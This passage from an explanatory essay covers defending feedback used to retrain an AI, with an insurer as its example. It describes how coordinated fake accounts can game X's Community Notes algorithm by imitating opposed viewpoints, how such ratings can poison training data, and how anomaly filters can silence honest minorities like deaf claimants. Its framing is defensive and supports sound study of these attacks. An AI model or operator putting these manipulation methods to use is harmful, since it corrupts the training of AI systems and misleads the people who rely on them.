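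However, the algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so one group can pretend to be two opposed ones. In simulations with X's data, Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten ratings could push as many as 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The figure was 7.0% when they allowed only viewpoints that their simulated accounts had successfully imitated. So few ratings could not push any of the lowest-scoring notes, which were already in the "not helpful" range, over the threshold.

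These figures apply to the core calculation without X's other safeguards, and they don't account for honest users who might vote a bad note down once it appeared. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at X, so they have unusual access but also a stake in the system appearing secure.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its simulations, bad raters making up only 5–20% of the total could make the algorithm fail completely, depending on how polarised the other raters were. Coordinated raters could also suppress the helpful notes they targeted while leaving most others alone. Because the raters were simulated, the percentages are a weak guide to the real system, but both studies show that requiring agreement isn't enough by itself.

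X has since added a check that compares a note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X had asked to rate it. If the two differ too much, the note doesn't appear. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if a system asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. The insurer could similarly invite a random sample of claimants to rate their letters and compare those ratings with unprompted ones. A large difference would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove a campaign, because claimants who choose to send ratings may honestly hold different views from the rest.

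Requiring agreement leaves a lot of feedback unused. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Many of the notes still waiting may not have deserved to appear, but useful notes can also remain in that group. The insurer could look for changes that both paid and refused claimants like, which would probably make its letters clearer. It couldn't use this method to settle whether a refusal was correct, because the two groups have different interests.

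### Honest people who look suspicious

Most other defences try to identify accounts that deserve less trust. X requires raters to verify a phone number, which Selvam and colleagues estimate costs an attacker about $3 a month per account. Stricter identity checks would cost attackers more but also exclude some honest users. Tests that distinguish people from bots slow everybody down.

A system can also give more weight to feedback from accounts with a good record. If a good record means a long history, attackers can prepare accounts in advance, and feedback from honest newcomers counts for less. If it means agreeing with other users, people with unusual needs lose influence each time they report a problem that others don't have. The insurer could instead base an account's record on how often experts had confirmed its complaints, but most claimants would never file enough complaints for this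 to work.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns, such as a group of accounts that keep rating the same things in the same way. X uses this too, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. This makes it harder to reuse accounts for many attacks, but is less useful against accounts that attack only once.

A minority giving honest feedback can produce the same patterns. Suppose the insurer starts sending letters that tell claimants to phone for an explanation. Most people like the new letters, but deaf claimants can't make the call. Many of them give one star, and an association for deaf people encourages its members to do the same. The insurer sees a burst of very similar ratings that contradict the majority.

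Suppose there are 10,000 raters, of whom 100 are false accounts and 300 are deaf claimants. An anomaly detector flags 90 of the false accounts, 90 of the deaf claimants and 1% of the other 9,600, or 96 people. About two-thirds of the flagged accounts are honest. If the insurer deletes them all, it loses 30% of the ratings from deaf claimants but only 1% of those from everyone else, which would make the letters look even more popular than they are.

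Other defences would fail the deaf claimants as well. A group that makes up 3% of raters can barely shift a median, and a rule that requires agreement would change nothing until hearing people also objected to a letter that suits them. Warner and colleagues cite research showing that moderation algorithms can misclassify content in ways that harm groups such as Black people, trans people and people with mental illness. People whom a system treats badly have good reason to give unusual feedback, so filtering it out also removes the evidence of the problem.

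The insurer could reduce this harm by looking for signs that accounts share an owner and giving less weight to shared opinions. It could also check whether its filter removes more ratings from some groups than others. To do that, it would need to know who belongs to each group, and many people would rather not tell an insurer about a disability.

### Expert audits before training

Experts can judge whether a complaint is right, even if few people make it. But random checks are as inefficient for finding an attack as they are for finding letters that mislead a few vulnerable claimants. In the MIT test with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, an expert who read 200 examples at random would see only about two poisoned ones on average, and would have to recognise them.

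It would be better to group the ratings by subject and have experts examine groups that have changed suddenly or that depend on a few accounts. The insurer's engineers could then train trial versions of the AI with and without each suspicious group. If the two versions decide the same claims differently, an expert can open the files and determine which is right. These checks take computing power and expert time, delay retraining, and work only for questions that the experts can answer.

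Suppose an expert reviews 30 of the refusals that the claims firm's customers gave one star and finds that 29 were correct. The engineers can then train on her decisions, including her correction of the one mistake, instead of on the ratings. She also reads the letters that deaf claimants rated and finds that the letters offer only a phone number for getting an explanation. The insurer should keep those ratings and add another way to get one.
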